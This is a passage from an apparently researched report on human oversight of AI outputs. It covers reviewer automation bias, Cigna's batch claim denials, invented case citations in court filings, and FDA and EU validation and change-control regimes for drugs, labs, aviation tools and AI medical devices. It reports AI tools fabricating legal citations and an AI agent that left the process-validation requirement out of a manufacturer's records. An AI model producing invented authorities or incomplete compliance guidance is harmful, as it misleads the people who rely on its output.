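Researchers have measured the spoiling rate much less often. One of the few figures comes from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts reviewed ratings of teaching videos by a panel of language models. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If they had overruled the models every time they disagreed, review would have helped only if the system was wrong in more than 18.5% of its ratings. In fact, they rarely changed their own ratings, even when they had spotted a bad output.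 That protects the machine's correct answers, but it also means that errors reviewers notice can go uncorrected, so a study that counts only what they notice will overstate how well review protects against errors.

Other evidence suggests that skilled people often reject good advice. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the question have found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate, and that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, some with a language model and some without. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

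The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which favours the machine. Missing a cancer is much worse than calling a healthy woman back for another test. If correcting one of the machine's errors does ten times as much good as spoiling a correct output does harm, the break-even point becomes *s* ÷ (10*c* + *s*), or about 0.3%. A radiologist who overrules a very accurate model too often may still be worth having if the errors they catch are the serious ones.

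The rates at which reviewers overrule wrong outputs and correct ones will also change when the model changes. Reviewers who see few errors may check less carefully and overrule less often, which lowers both rates. If both reach zero, the reviewer's signature has no effect on any output.

### Review in ordinary work

Doctors at the insurer Cigna came close to that extreme, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each denial. Two months of denials took them about 100 hours in all. According to ProPublica, one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month, which would have taken 20 hours at the average speed. According to Rucker and colleagues, an algorithm flagged claims for tests and procedures that Cigna did not accept for the patient's diagnosis, and doctors then signed the denials in batches. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a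 former Cigna doctor who told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

These figures show that the doctors must have caught very few of the wrong denials, because the system let them deny a claim without opening the patient's file. The figures do not show how many denials were wrong, and an algorithm that only matches codes may be right most of the time. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members have sued the company in California, arguing that it did not review their claims fairly or thoroughly.

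Some reviewers instead leave most of the machine's work unused. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the AI-written drafts for patient messages. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, which added to the reading. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' cases for specialists. A classifier did little better than chance at telling the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not, so there was no sign that doctors were copying the chatbot's assessments. That is reassuring about automation bias, though doctors who ignored the chatbot would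 have produced the same result.

Courts provide the largest public record of failed review. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material AI had made up, usually a citation to a nonexistent case. The database held 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by late November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

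Most of the people involved were representing themselves. The legal data company Vaquill AI (2026) counted the American entries in October and found 885 from people representing themselves and 587 involving a lawyer. The cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Looking up a case takes a minute or two, so even a cursory review should have caught these errors.

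The count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people used AI and filed sound papers, or how many invented cases went unnoticed. It includes warnings as well as punishments. Charlotin does not think the number is large, "all things considered". The database covers courts in dozens of countries, which handle far more filings than the few thousand it lists.

The number of cases per quarter has started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. If he is right, fewer errors are reaching lawyers, who may be no better at checking than they were.

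As models improve, a reviewer has fewer errors to find but needs more time and knowledge to find each one. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes what it takes to catch each kind of mistake. A free search tool can expose an invented case. If a brief cites a real case for something it does not support, someone has to read the case to find the error. If a brief gives up an argument that would have helped the client, only a lawyer who knows the client's situation will notice. Even the strongest models sometimes concede points needlessly or rely on decisions that a court has since set aside.

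### Ways to make reviewers better

Pesapane's team in Milan found that it barely helped to have reviewers reach their own view before seeing the machine's answer. Radiologists who had already read the mammogram changed a correct judgement to match the AI's wrong rating in 33.9% of the altered cases, compared with 36.1% for those who saw the rating first.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-aided pathology, experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, the AI's advice moved them from one side of the 25% threshold to the other. They moved from wrong to right 29 times and from right to wrong 38 times. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it appeared to make the resulting mistakes larger.

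The Milan researchers still suggest that radiologists do a first reading without the software and record it in writing. They also suggest teaching with cases where the radiologist and the software disagreed. But the extra reading takes up much of the time that the software was meant to save.

Explanations have had mixed results. When the Milan software added a heatmap showing which parts of the image had influenced it, radiologists followed its wrong ratings about half as often, in 17.8% of cases when they saw the rating first. However, every reader did the heatmap round last, so practice may explain some of the improvement. *From model failure to system harm* describes another randomized study, of 457 clinicians, in which advice from a biased AI made the clinicians' diagnoses less accurate by 11.3 points. Showing them an explanation in the form of an image gave no significant protection.

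Written explanations can make reviewers more likely to accept a machine's mistakes. In a study that Jiyoung Song's team in Seoul published in August 2026, ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with help from language models. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that better rationales made the readers less likely to reject correct suggestions but raised the odds of their accepting an incorrect one by 71%. In one case, four out of five readers accepted a wrong tumour diagnosis that came with a persuasive description of the scan. This is a problem for the FDA's exemption for software whose reasoning a clinician can review, since a fluent account of that reasoning may persuade clinicians without helping them check it.

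Making corrections easy seems to matter too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment with 2,784 people who checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they already had a favourable view of AI. Signing a draft takes one click, but rewriting it may take ten minutes, so an employer that wants real review has to give reviewers that time.

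Expertise was the most consistent protection against accepting an AI's mistakes. In the Seoul study, expert readers' odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about half those of less expert readers. In Milan, the least experienced radiologists followed the AI's wrong ratings 41.7% of the time, against 30.0% for the most experienced. The Milan comparison is weak because it included only six readers, but Dratsch's results also suggest that experience helps.

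Heavy use of AI may wear that expertise away. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented a loss of skill among endoscopists, the doctors who look for growths in the bowel, after they worked with AI assistance. The federal minimum for the number of mammograms a physician must read does not require any to be read without software, so a radiologist could meet it while rarely making an unaided judgement.

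Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, warned in an editorial on the Nottingham study that experienced radiologists who are used to a good system might overlook changes in its performance after a software update. Hall quotes her advice that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

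## Fields that replaced item-by-item inspection with validated processes

Clauser wants hospitals to test their software regularly on cases with known answers. Drug factories and blood laboratories already work this way because nobody there can inspect every item. Testing a tablet usually destroys it, and a large hospital laboratory may report thousands of results a day. People who build aircraft software and compilers (programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run) have also had to choose between validating a process and checking each output, and have described that choice more precisely.

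### Sterile medicines and validated processes

To test injections for sterility, manufacturers usually take 20 containers from a large batch and wait 14 days to see whether anything grows. If one container in every 1,000 is contaminated, the batch passes about 98% of the time.

Heat gives better evidence. At a fixed temperature, the number of living microbes falls tenfold in each interval of a certain length, which microbiologists call the D-value. So after *t* minutes

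expected survivors = starting number × 10^(−*t*/*D*)

If a container starts with 100 microbes and their D-value is 1.5 minutes, 12 minutes of heat leaves an expected 0.000001 survivors, or about one contaminated container in a million. A factory can demonstrate a rate that low by recording that every part of the load stayed hot enough for long enough. Sterility tests would require an impractical number of samples to do the same.

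Regulators therefore let some manufacturers skip the test, an arrangement called parametric release. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) limits it to products sterilised in their final containers. The manufacturer needs the regulator's permission and must show for each batch that the load met the validated conditions. The officials who assess the product and those who inspect the factory decide jointly whether to grant or withdraw permission, according to *Annex 17, Parametric Release*, an older text from PIC/S, an international group of medicines inspectorates. Under PIC/S's *Guidance on Parametric Release*, a factory that revalidates its steriliser must meet the same acceptance criteria as before.

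The FDA applies the same reasoning to drug manufacture generally. FDA's *Process Validation* (2011) defines validation as collecting evidence, from the design of a process through commercial production, that it can consistently deliver good products. The guidance has three stages:

1. In process design, the manufacturer works out, often at small scale, which materials and settings affect the product and how to control them.
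2. In process qualification, the manufacturer checks the equipment, and then its usual staff make commercial batches under normal conditions. They sample more heavily than they will later, against criteria fixed in advance. Sales normally cannot begin until this stage succeeds.
3. In continued process verification, the manufacturer collects data from every production run and looks for trends, for as long as it makes the drug.

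To change the process, staff must describe and justify the change and get approval from the company's quality unit. Depending on the change's likely effect, the manufacturer may have to repeat parts of the design and qualification work, and it must also notify the FDA of some changes. The FDA continues to enforce this standard. In July 2026 it reminded a manufacturer, in *Island Kinetics Inc. dba Covalence Laboratories* (2026), that successful qualification must come before sale and "ongoing vigilant oversight" after it.

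### The signature on each batch

Drug manufacturing still requires signatures, even with validated processes. In the European Union, a Qualified Person, a professional whose training and duties are set by law, must certify every batch before it goes on sale. A single certification may cover hundreds of thousands of tablets. The Qualified Person relies largely on records and colleagues' work to confirm that the factory made and checked the batch as the law and the product's licence require.

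In real-time release testing, drug manufacturers measure the material during production, for example by shining infrared light through tablets on the line, and these measurements replace tests of the finished product. The EU's current rules took effect on 26 December 2018, according to ECA Academy's *Revised Annex 17* (2018). For a property controlled in this way, EMA has the manufacturer enter "Complies if tested" on the batch's certificate. If the real-time results fail, the manufacturer may not test finished tablets instead to get the batch released.

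A hospital could copy this arrangement for X-ray reports that no radiologist reads. Each evening a named radiologist would sign to confirm that the approved version of the software was running, that the images came from approved scanners, and that the share of X-rays the software passed as normal was within set limits. Signing would take minutes and make someone responsible. These checks would not catch an individual missed tumour, and the hospital would have to tell patients this.

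In the United States, the manufacturer's quality unit reviews the production records before releasing a batch. The FDA's warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (April 2026) concerned a Michigan maker of homeopathic products that had used AI agents to write its specifications, procedures and production records. The company had never validated its process, and the owner told investigators that the AI agent had not mentioned the requirement. The FDA replied that an authorized member of the quality unit must review and clear any AI output the company uses. Such a review would have caught this omission only if the reviewer already knew the law.

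### Europe's draft rules for AI in drug factories

PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft supplement to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) rules, would permit only locked AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would limit generative AI to non-critical work, with qualified staff responsible for checking that its outputs are suitable.

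Suppose a factory wants software to inspect filled vials for specks of glass. Under the draft, the software must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory first has to measure how many specks its human inspectors miss. Developers must not see the test images. The factory should consider having the software mark doubtful vials as "undecided". It must also assess every change to the model, the surrounding system or the vials themselves, and fully justify any decision not to retest.

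The draft also allows a manufacturer to test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then monitor that person's training and consistency, as it would for any manual process, and in critical cases a person may have to review or test every output.

*What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, an article by compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari in Pharmaceutical Online, describes reviewers failing in this role. A drug company used AI to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from approved procedure, and its quality team approved each rating. A later review of several months' ratings, grouped by site, found no high ratings for one packaging site. The model had learned from a site that made sterile products, so it relied on words such as "sterile". Some of the packaging site's deviations should have been rated high,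 but each rating had looked reasonable by itself. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it was not trained on.

The ban on generative AI in critical uses may not last. The consultation closed in October 2025 with about 1,300 comments, and EMA (2026) expected to publish the final text by the end of 2026. Industry groups asked for a way to use language models in critical applications. EMA then arranged a workshop on possible safeguards for 30 June and 1 July 2026, according to its *Good manufacturing practice*. It asked experts how safeguards could stay effective when the underlying model changes, and whether some decisions are too critical for any combination of safeguards and human oversight. The annex was still a draft in early November.

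Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, objects that some of the draft's requirements would be hard for even well-intentioned companies to meet. Most companies have never measured the error rate of the people a model would replace. And like a lawyer using a vendor's AI tool, a company that uses a supplier's language model over the internet may not know when to retest it. Drapeau proposes approving each combination of person, system version and task, which the company would reassess if any part changed.

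Under this proposal, a supplier that updated its model monthly would create a need to reassess every reviewer who signs off outputs each month, because reviewers may catch more or fewer errors when the model changes.

### Blood tests and cervical smears

Clinical laboratories release many blood results without anyone looking at them, a practice called autoverification. A computer checks each result against rules the laboratory has chosen. It may hold a result that is dangerously high, differs sharply from the patient's result the day before, or comes from a damaged sample. Broken red blood cells leak potassium, for example, so a high potassium reading from such a sample may be false. Results that pass every rule go straight to the doctor, and a technologist examines the rest.

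The College of American Pathologists, which accredits many US laboratories, requires a laboratory's director to give written approval for releasing results automatically. The laboratory must validate the release rules before using them and test them again after any change that could affect them. Laboratories also run control samples with known values through their analysers, typically every day, and staff can suspend automatic release if the controls fail. Few AI products have such an easy daily check of the whole process from input to output.

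Cervical screening is a closer match for AI, since it depends on judging images. In the traditional smear test, a technologist searches a slide of cells for signs of cancer or its precursors. US federal rules require a more senior reviewer to examine the abnormal slides. They also require a second look at no fewer than 10% of the cases the technologist called negative, including some chosen at random and some from women at higher risk, before the laboratory reports those results. Laboratories with only one qualified person are exempt. When a woman is found to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory must also re-examine her negative slides from the previous five years, if it still has them.

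Randomly rechecking 10% of slides will find only about a tenth of the missed abnormalities, so it is mainly useful for showing how often each technologist misses them. It also takes up skilled reviewers' time. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2016), proposed counting rechecked slides towards the reviewer's workload limit, which would stop laboratories from adding them to a full day's work.

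In 1998 the FDA approved AutoPap, a machine later sold as FocalPoint, which scored each slide and let laboratories file up to 25% of successfully processed slides with no human review. Technologists read the others, and the machine picked out at least 15% of slides for a second reading. The approval excluded slides from high-risk women. Like ChestLink, AutoPap worked without a reader only on the cases that looked most clearly normal.

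The British MAVARIC trial, published in 2011, compared manual reading with reading guided by such machines, using samples from more than 70,000 women. Machine-guided reading was about 8% less sensitive, in relative terms, for the precancerous changes that matter most, and the researchers advised against it for primary screening. Several countries, including England, Australia and the Netherlands, have since begun screening with a laboratory test for the human papillomavirus, and technologists there now look for abnormal cells mainly in samples that test positive. A chemical test with known controls was easier to validate than a person or machine reading images.

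### Aircraft software

Aviation regulators normally judge aircraft software by the standard DO-178C, which has a companion, DO-330, for the tools that developers use. If a tool removes, reduces or automates a step that DO-178C requires, the developer must either verify the tool's output as DO-178C prescribes or qualify the tool, which means showing that it is fit for that job. A tool whose output is verified this way needs no qualification, so its supplier can change it at any time.

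The amount of evidence depends on what the tool could do wrong:

| What the tool does | Demand for the most critical software |
|---|---|
| Writes code that will fly, so it could introduce an error | TQL-1, the highest of five levels |
| Checks software, and its result also justifies skipping other work | TQL-4 |
| Checks software, so it could only miss an error | TQL-5, the lowest |

The highest tool qualification level (TQL) is about as demanding as the rules for flight-control software itself, so a company saves effort only if it will use the tool a great deal. If the developer releases a new version of the tool or runs it in a new environment, they must analyse the effects and repeat the affected tests. DO-178C's predecessor allowed developers to qualify only tools that gave the same output for the same input, and Annex 22 would set a similar limit for AI models. Similarly, if a device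 manufacturer cannot fully verify the results of a process, FDA inspectors confirm that it validated the process.

An engineer could therefore use a language model to write flight software today without qualifying the model, provided that the team verified the code in full. Full verification includes reviews against written requirements and tests that trace to those requirements. For the most critical software, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Reading and approving the code would not be enough. By that standard, most sign-offs by doctors and lawyers on AI output would not remove the need to qualify the tool.

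### Compilers

An error in a compiler can put a fault into a program whose source code is correct. Computer scientists have two ways to rule this out, each with a mathematical guarantee.

Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France wrote CompCert, a compiler for the C language, together with a proof that a computer has checked. Leaving aside programs whose meaning the language does not define, the proof establishes that

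for every source program *S*: if Compile(*S*) = *T*, then *T* does only what *S* allows

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported finding more than 325 previously unknown bugs by feeding randomly generated programs to many C compilers. In CompCert, a compiler that is partly proved correct, they found errors in parts the proof did not cover, but in about six years of processor time they found no case in which the proved parts produced wrong code.

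Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed the alternative, translation validation, in 1998. After each run of the compiler, a separate checking program compares the source with the translation. Its guarantee is

if Check(*S*, *T*) = yes, then *T* does only what *S* allows

The second statement doesn't mention the compiler, so the compiler's makers can rewrite it, or replace it with one that nobody understands, without changing what a "yes" from the checker means. But CompCert's guarantee applies to one compiler, and someone must repair the proof whenever the proved parts change. The early versions of CompCert took about three person-years. CompCert itself combines the two methods: for one difficult step, deciding which values to keep in the processor's fastest storage, it runs an unproved program and then a proved checker on the result.

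In translation validation, a checker may reject a correct translation because it cannot find the proof, and the developer must then compile that part more simply. A checker may also cover only part of the problem. Alive2, a 2021 tool for the widely used LLVM compiler system, examines loops only up to a fixed number of repetitions, though it still found 47 new bugs.

Checking outputs beats certifying the system here because the checker meets all four conditions for a real review, and its accuracy does not decline after a thousand correct translations. Most importantly, it can check each translation against the source program, which defines what a correct translation is. A second AI model judging an X-ray report would have no such definition to check against, and somebody would also have to validate that model and keep it unchanged.

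Some AI work comes with such a definition. A program that checks formal proofs can accept or reject a mathematical argument no matter which model wrote it. Software that looks up every case cited in a legal brief also keeps working when the model is updated, though it catches only invented cases.

### How far AI systems fit

Where these fields stopped inspecting every item, the outputs were narrow, the defects were measurable, and the process stayed the same between validations. ChestLink fits this pattern fairly well. It either reports an X-ray as normal or leaves it to a radiologist, other radiologists can recheck a set of its reports, and its maker can keep the model unchanged between validations. A tool that drafts replies to patients fits less well. Two doctors may disagree about whether a draft has a harmful omission, so a hospital cannot easily count the tool's errors, let alone set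 a limit on them.

Microbiologists can predict what an extra minute in a steriliser will do because they know how heat kills microbes, but no comparable theory predicts how even a narrow, locked model that reads X-rays will behave on a new scanner. Small changes to a model can also have large effects. Retraining on a few thousand extra images may improve its average performance and still make it worse at detecting one kind of tumour. A drug maker can sometimes argue from theory that a change is harmless, but an AI developer usually has to test it.

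How often a maker can change its product depends on how quickly it can measure defects. A sterility test takes 14 days, and a laboratory can run its control samples in minutes, but counting interval cancers in the Swedish screening trial took years. Until such results arrive, the maker of a mammogram reader can test each new version only against stored mammograms with known outcomes.

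## How a predetermined change control plan works

In the United States, if a change could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of a device cleared through the 510(k) route, the maker must send the FDA a new marketing submission before releasing the changed device. For a device with premarket approval (PMA), any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement. These rules cover improvements, so a maker that retrains an AI mammogram reader to find more cancers usually has to apply again, even if the new version did well on stored mammograms. The maker does not have to apply again if the FDA has already accepted the change in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

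### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA proposed such plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency was accepting them for some time before Congress expressly authorized them. Congress did so in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section, as published in the U.S. Code, covers devices of every kind, including those with no software.

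Section 515C requires the device to be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot get a weak product onto the market by promising to improve it. The section also allows only the version that the FDA itself cleared or approved to serve as a predicate for later 510(k) submissions. Otherwise a competitor could claim equivalence to an updated version that no regulator had examined. The updated version can become a predicate once the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

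FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives advice on writing a plan for AI software, but does not bind makers or the agency. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found that it differed little from the 2023 draft. The FDA reissued the guidance under the same title on 18 August 2025. The 2025 version keeps the three parts of a plan and the three routes to market. It also has a decision flowchart and example scenarios, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

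### The three parts of a plan

Suppose the maker of an X-ray reader expects hospitals to buy a new brand of scanner. The first part of its plan, the Description of Modifications, lists the change (retraining the model on images from the new scanner), the reason for it, and the sensitivity and specificity the new version must reach. It also specifies whether software or staff will install the update, whether every hospital will get the same version, and how often updates will come.

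The second part, the Modification Protocol, describes how the maker will develop, test and release each listed change. The FDA recommends four headings:

| Heading | What the maker settles in advance | For the new scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Where new data will come from, who decides the right answers, and how test data stay hidden from developers | Test images come from hospitals that supplied no training images |
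| Retraining | Which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining | Retraining starts once the maker has 5,000 images from the scanner |
| Performance evaluation | Measures, pass marks, sample size and statistical tests | Sensitivity on the new scanner must match that on the old ones |
| Update procedures | How the update reaches users, what they learn about it, and how the maker monitors it afterwards | Hospitals receive release notes and a new version number |

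The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. It asks how the maker will prevent a gain in sensitivity from causing an unacceptable loss of specificity. If the maker plans to reuse the same test images for several updates, the agency also asks how it will keep developers from learning too much about the images from the results.

The third part, the Impact Assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that flags X-rays showing misplaced feeding tubes. Its plan includes retraining the model to raise sensitivity and supporting more X-ray machines. Each change might be safe alone, but the retrained model could do worse on images from the new machines, so the maker has to consider them together.

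When the FDA authorizes a plan, it approves a test for future versions but does not see the results before those versions are released. The maker produces the evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keeps it in its own files. If the maker later applies for some other change, the FDA wants a summary of the updates made under the plan but does not intend to re-examine whether those updates were adequate.

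Much therefore depends on the maker's quality system, meaning its internal procedures for controlling design, production and records. The FDA must refuse a plan in a PMA if the maker's production methods or controls break the quality rules. It may refuse a plan in a 510(k) if violations of those rules are likely to create a serious risk to health.

### Deciding whether a plan covers an update

With an authorized plan, the maker takes four steps for each update:

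1. It checks that the plan lists the change. If not, the ordinary rules apply, and a significant change needs a new submission. The maker of the feeding-tube software, for instance, could not use its plan to add detection of a collapsed lung, even if the new function were just as accurate.
2. It develops and tests the change as the protocol describes. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists the change, but the company has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission.
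3. It compares the results with the pass marks. If the new version fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the change.
4. If the version passes, the maker documents the change, updates the labelling, tells users as the plan provides, and releases it.

Baumhardt notes that under the final guidance only an "unresolvable" test failure blocks a change. If the maker traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a damaged data file, it may test again. The restriction on retesting matters because a poor version can pass by luck. If a version just bad enough that it should fail has a 5% chance of passing a single test, it has about a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests.

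The maker does not have to use its plan. It can drop a listed change or send the FDA a new submission for it without breaking the plan.

### Fewer false alarms in intensive care

The FDA's most detailed example is software that monitors an intensive care patient's heart trace, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects that the patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer's plan includes retraining the model on more data to reduce false alarms. The retrained model must give significantly fewer false alarms, and its sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. This margin is the largest drop in sensitivity that still counts as "no worse".

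The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original model detects 90% of episodes of instability and the margin is 3 percentage points. The maker runs both models on stored recordings of 1,000 episodes. The original detects 900 and the retrained model 895. The retrained model misses 35 that the original detected, and detects 30 that the original missed.

The observed loss is half a percentage point, but a different 1,000 episodes might show a larger one. The test therefore looks at the largest loss that is still plausible. If the new model loses *b* episodes and gains *c* out of *n*, the lower 95% limit for the change in sensitivity is approximately

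(*c* − *b*) ÷ *n* − 1.645 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

Here the limit is −1.8 points, which is within the margin, so the model passes on sensitivity. If the maker had used only 200 episodes and found the same percentages, the limit would have been −3.5 points and the model would have failed. A maker could influence the outcome by choosing its sample size after seeing some results, so the FDA asks makers to explain in advance how they will choose it.

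Choosing the margin is a clinical judgement. A margin of 3 percentage points means accepting a model that might miss up to 30 more episodes in every 1,000. Doctors might agree to that if staff have begun to ignore an alarm that sounds too often, but not otherwise.

If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker updates the labelling, informs hospitals and releases the new model without a submission. The FDA also describes a retrained model that is no better at either task but turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker would like to advertise this ability but needs a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The new model would also have missed the plan's target, because its false-alarm rate had not improved.

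### Limits on what a plan can do

The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes, each of which the maker can test. An aim such as "improve accuracy over time" would be too vague. The agency has no fixed list of acceptable changes, because a change that is safe in a low-risk device may be too risky in another. It encourages makers to ask for feedback on a draft plan before they apply.

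Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA also generally expects the indications for use, meaning the condition and patients the device is for, to stay the same. Baumhardt sees some "wiggle room" because the agency may accept certain changes to them, such as naming an additional device that works with the software.

A maker that wants to revise its plan normally needs a new review, because the revision changes which versions can reach patients. Under the 510(k) route, it may be able to use a Special 510(k), an application for changes to a company's own device when well-established methods can evaluate those changes. A company cannot use a Special 510(k) to get its first plan, a restriction Baumhardt regrets.

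If a company releases a significant change that the plan does not list, or that did not follow the protocol, the device generally becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded", and US law forbids its sale. The FDA can seize such devices or seek a court order against the company.

### A real plan for outlining organs

MIM Software, a GE HealthCare company, makes Contour ProtégéAI+, which outlines organs on CT and MR scans so that clinicians planning radiotherapy can, for example, direct the beam away from healthy tissue. FDA (2026) cleared version 2.0 together with a change plan on 27 March, and GE HealthCare (2026) announced the clearance in June.

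The plan lists five changes:

- new models for CT or MR scans
- new models for cone-beam CT scans from three named Elekta systems
- retraining on better data
- retraining on model designs that the FDA has already cleared
- using existing CT models on the Elekta scans

MIM measures its outlines partly by the Dice score, which compares the software's outline *A* with an expert's outline *B*:

Dice = 2 × (volume inside both *A* and *B*) ÷ (volume of *A* + volume of *B*)

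Identical outlines score 1, and outlines that do not overlap score 0. The other main measure is the mean distance to agreement, the average gap between the two boundaries. Under the plan, the company would put a retrained outline of the bladder, for example, through three tests:

| Test | What the retrained outline needs |
|---|---|
| Boundary | An average gap below 3 mm, and no worse than in the latest release |
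| Overlap | A Dice score above a mark based on the product's published results, and no worse than in the latest release |
| Users' ratings | An average of at least 3 out of 5, where 3 means that small corrections take less time than starting afresh |

The outline has to pass any two of the three. An organ new to the software has no earlier release for comparison, so the Dice score of its outline must exceed 0.5 for a small structure, 0.65 for a medium one or 0.8 for a large one. The company also tests the model as a whole by measuring how much of the outlines a person would have to redraw, and checks its performance by age, sex, scanner and other groupings.

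The two-out-of-three rule allows an outline to qualify despite doing poorly on one measure. In the tests for the 2026 clearance, users gave the outline of the optic chiasm, where the optic nerves cross, an average of 2.6, but it qualified because it passed on boundary and overlap. For the clearance, MIM compared its models with one of its older products and counted a loss of up to 0.1 in average Dice score or 2 mm in average gap as "no worse". The public summary does not state the margins for future comparisons.

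Clinicians must review the outlines and edit them if necessary, so the plan relies on per-output sign-off to catch errors that its tests miss. These standards would be loose for a device that worked alone. Each customer also receives release notes and can decide whether to install the update. The software is not intended to outline tumours, and MIM could not add that function under the plan because it would change the intended use.

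### International principles

IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) sets out five principles. A plan should be focused and bounded, based on risk, based on evidence, transparent to users, and designed with the product's whole life in mind. The document covers all medical device software, whether or not it uses AI, and does not bind any country.

The IMDRF plan has the same three parts as the FDA's, but the middle one is a Change Plan with headings for performance evaluation and update procedures. It has no separate heading for retraining, which ordinary software does not need. IMDRF is more explicit than the FDA about pass marks, which it describes as "quantitative, statistically sound, appropriate to the risk, and clinically meaningful".

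Countries differ most in what they allow. Some may not accept plans at all, some may let makers revise a plan slightly without a new review, and some may forbid separate versions for individual hospitals or patients. They also disagree about which changes need a submission. A company that sells the same X-ray reader in several countries might have to wait for the slowest regulator before updating it everywhere, or support different versions in different countries.

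A plan also takes time to write and review, which can delay a product's launch. IMDRF suggests that a company worried about this leave the plan out of its first application and include it when it first applies to change the product.

### How plans fit the five kinds of change

A new use falls outside a plan almost by definition. In one FDA example, software helps primary care providers assess photographs of skin lesions. A version that gave its analysis directly to patients would need a new submission because it would introduce risks that the plan did not address.

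**A supplier's replacement of a foundation model** is also a poor fit for a change control plan. The device maker must describe each change and its retraining methods in advance, but the supplier may reveal neither. The maker also can't easily show that its test images are new to the model, since the supplier may have trained on them. A plan could plausibly cover the replacement if the maker can keep using the old model until the new one passes testing and has private test images that the supplier has never had. The FDA has indicated that it will consider changes based on generative AI, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025). But in June 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the agency had authorized any generative AI device.

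**Continuous learning** can be part of a plan, since the FDA is willing to consider changes that software makes automatically. It suggests that makers limit how far such updates can go and discuss them with the agency first. The practical obstacle is testing, because a model that changes every day needs a test every day, with a supply of cases for which someone has already established the right answer.

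A plan can also allow a model to be adapted to one site. The FDA's ventilator example includes retraining the model for patients with a particular disorder and releasing the new version only at the hospitals concerned. The plan must explain which local conditions justify a separate version. But a single hospital may have too few cases to test that version properly. In the alarm example, a model did not pass when tested on 200 episodes but would have passed on 1,000, and a hospital might need years to record that many.

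Planned retraining suits a change control plan best because the maker controls both the timing and the testing. The maker still has to choose which old model to compare the new one with. The alarm's maker must compare each new version with the original device, whereas MIM compares a retrained model's outlines with those of the latest release, which may be slightly worse than the release before it.

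## How repeated updates can erode a certified standard

Each of MIM's retrained outlines can be slightly worse than the last because a non-inferiority test allows a small loss every time. Repeated updates also give bad versions more chances to pass by luck, make a fixed set of test cases less reliable, and multiply the number of cases a maker needs to rule out rare errors.

### Small losses that add up

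Suppose a mammogram reader starts with a sensitivity of 90%, and its maker may release any version that is no more than 2 percentage points worse than the one before. The maker releases ten updates, each losing 1.5 points. If each update is tested on enough cases, all ten pass. The tenth version has a sensitivity of 75%, so it misses 250 of every 1,000 cancers, whereas the original missed 100.

If the maker compares every version with the original instead, the first update passes and the second fails, because it is 3 points below the original. With a margin of *m* points and *k* updates, the largest loss that correct test results allow is

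*k* × *m* when the maker compares each version with the one before

*m* when the maker compares every version with the original

Statisticians call this slow decline bio-creep. The name comes from drug trials, where a company may show that its new drug is no worse than the latest rival, after the rival's maker showed only that its drug was no worse than an older one.

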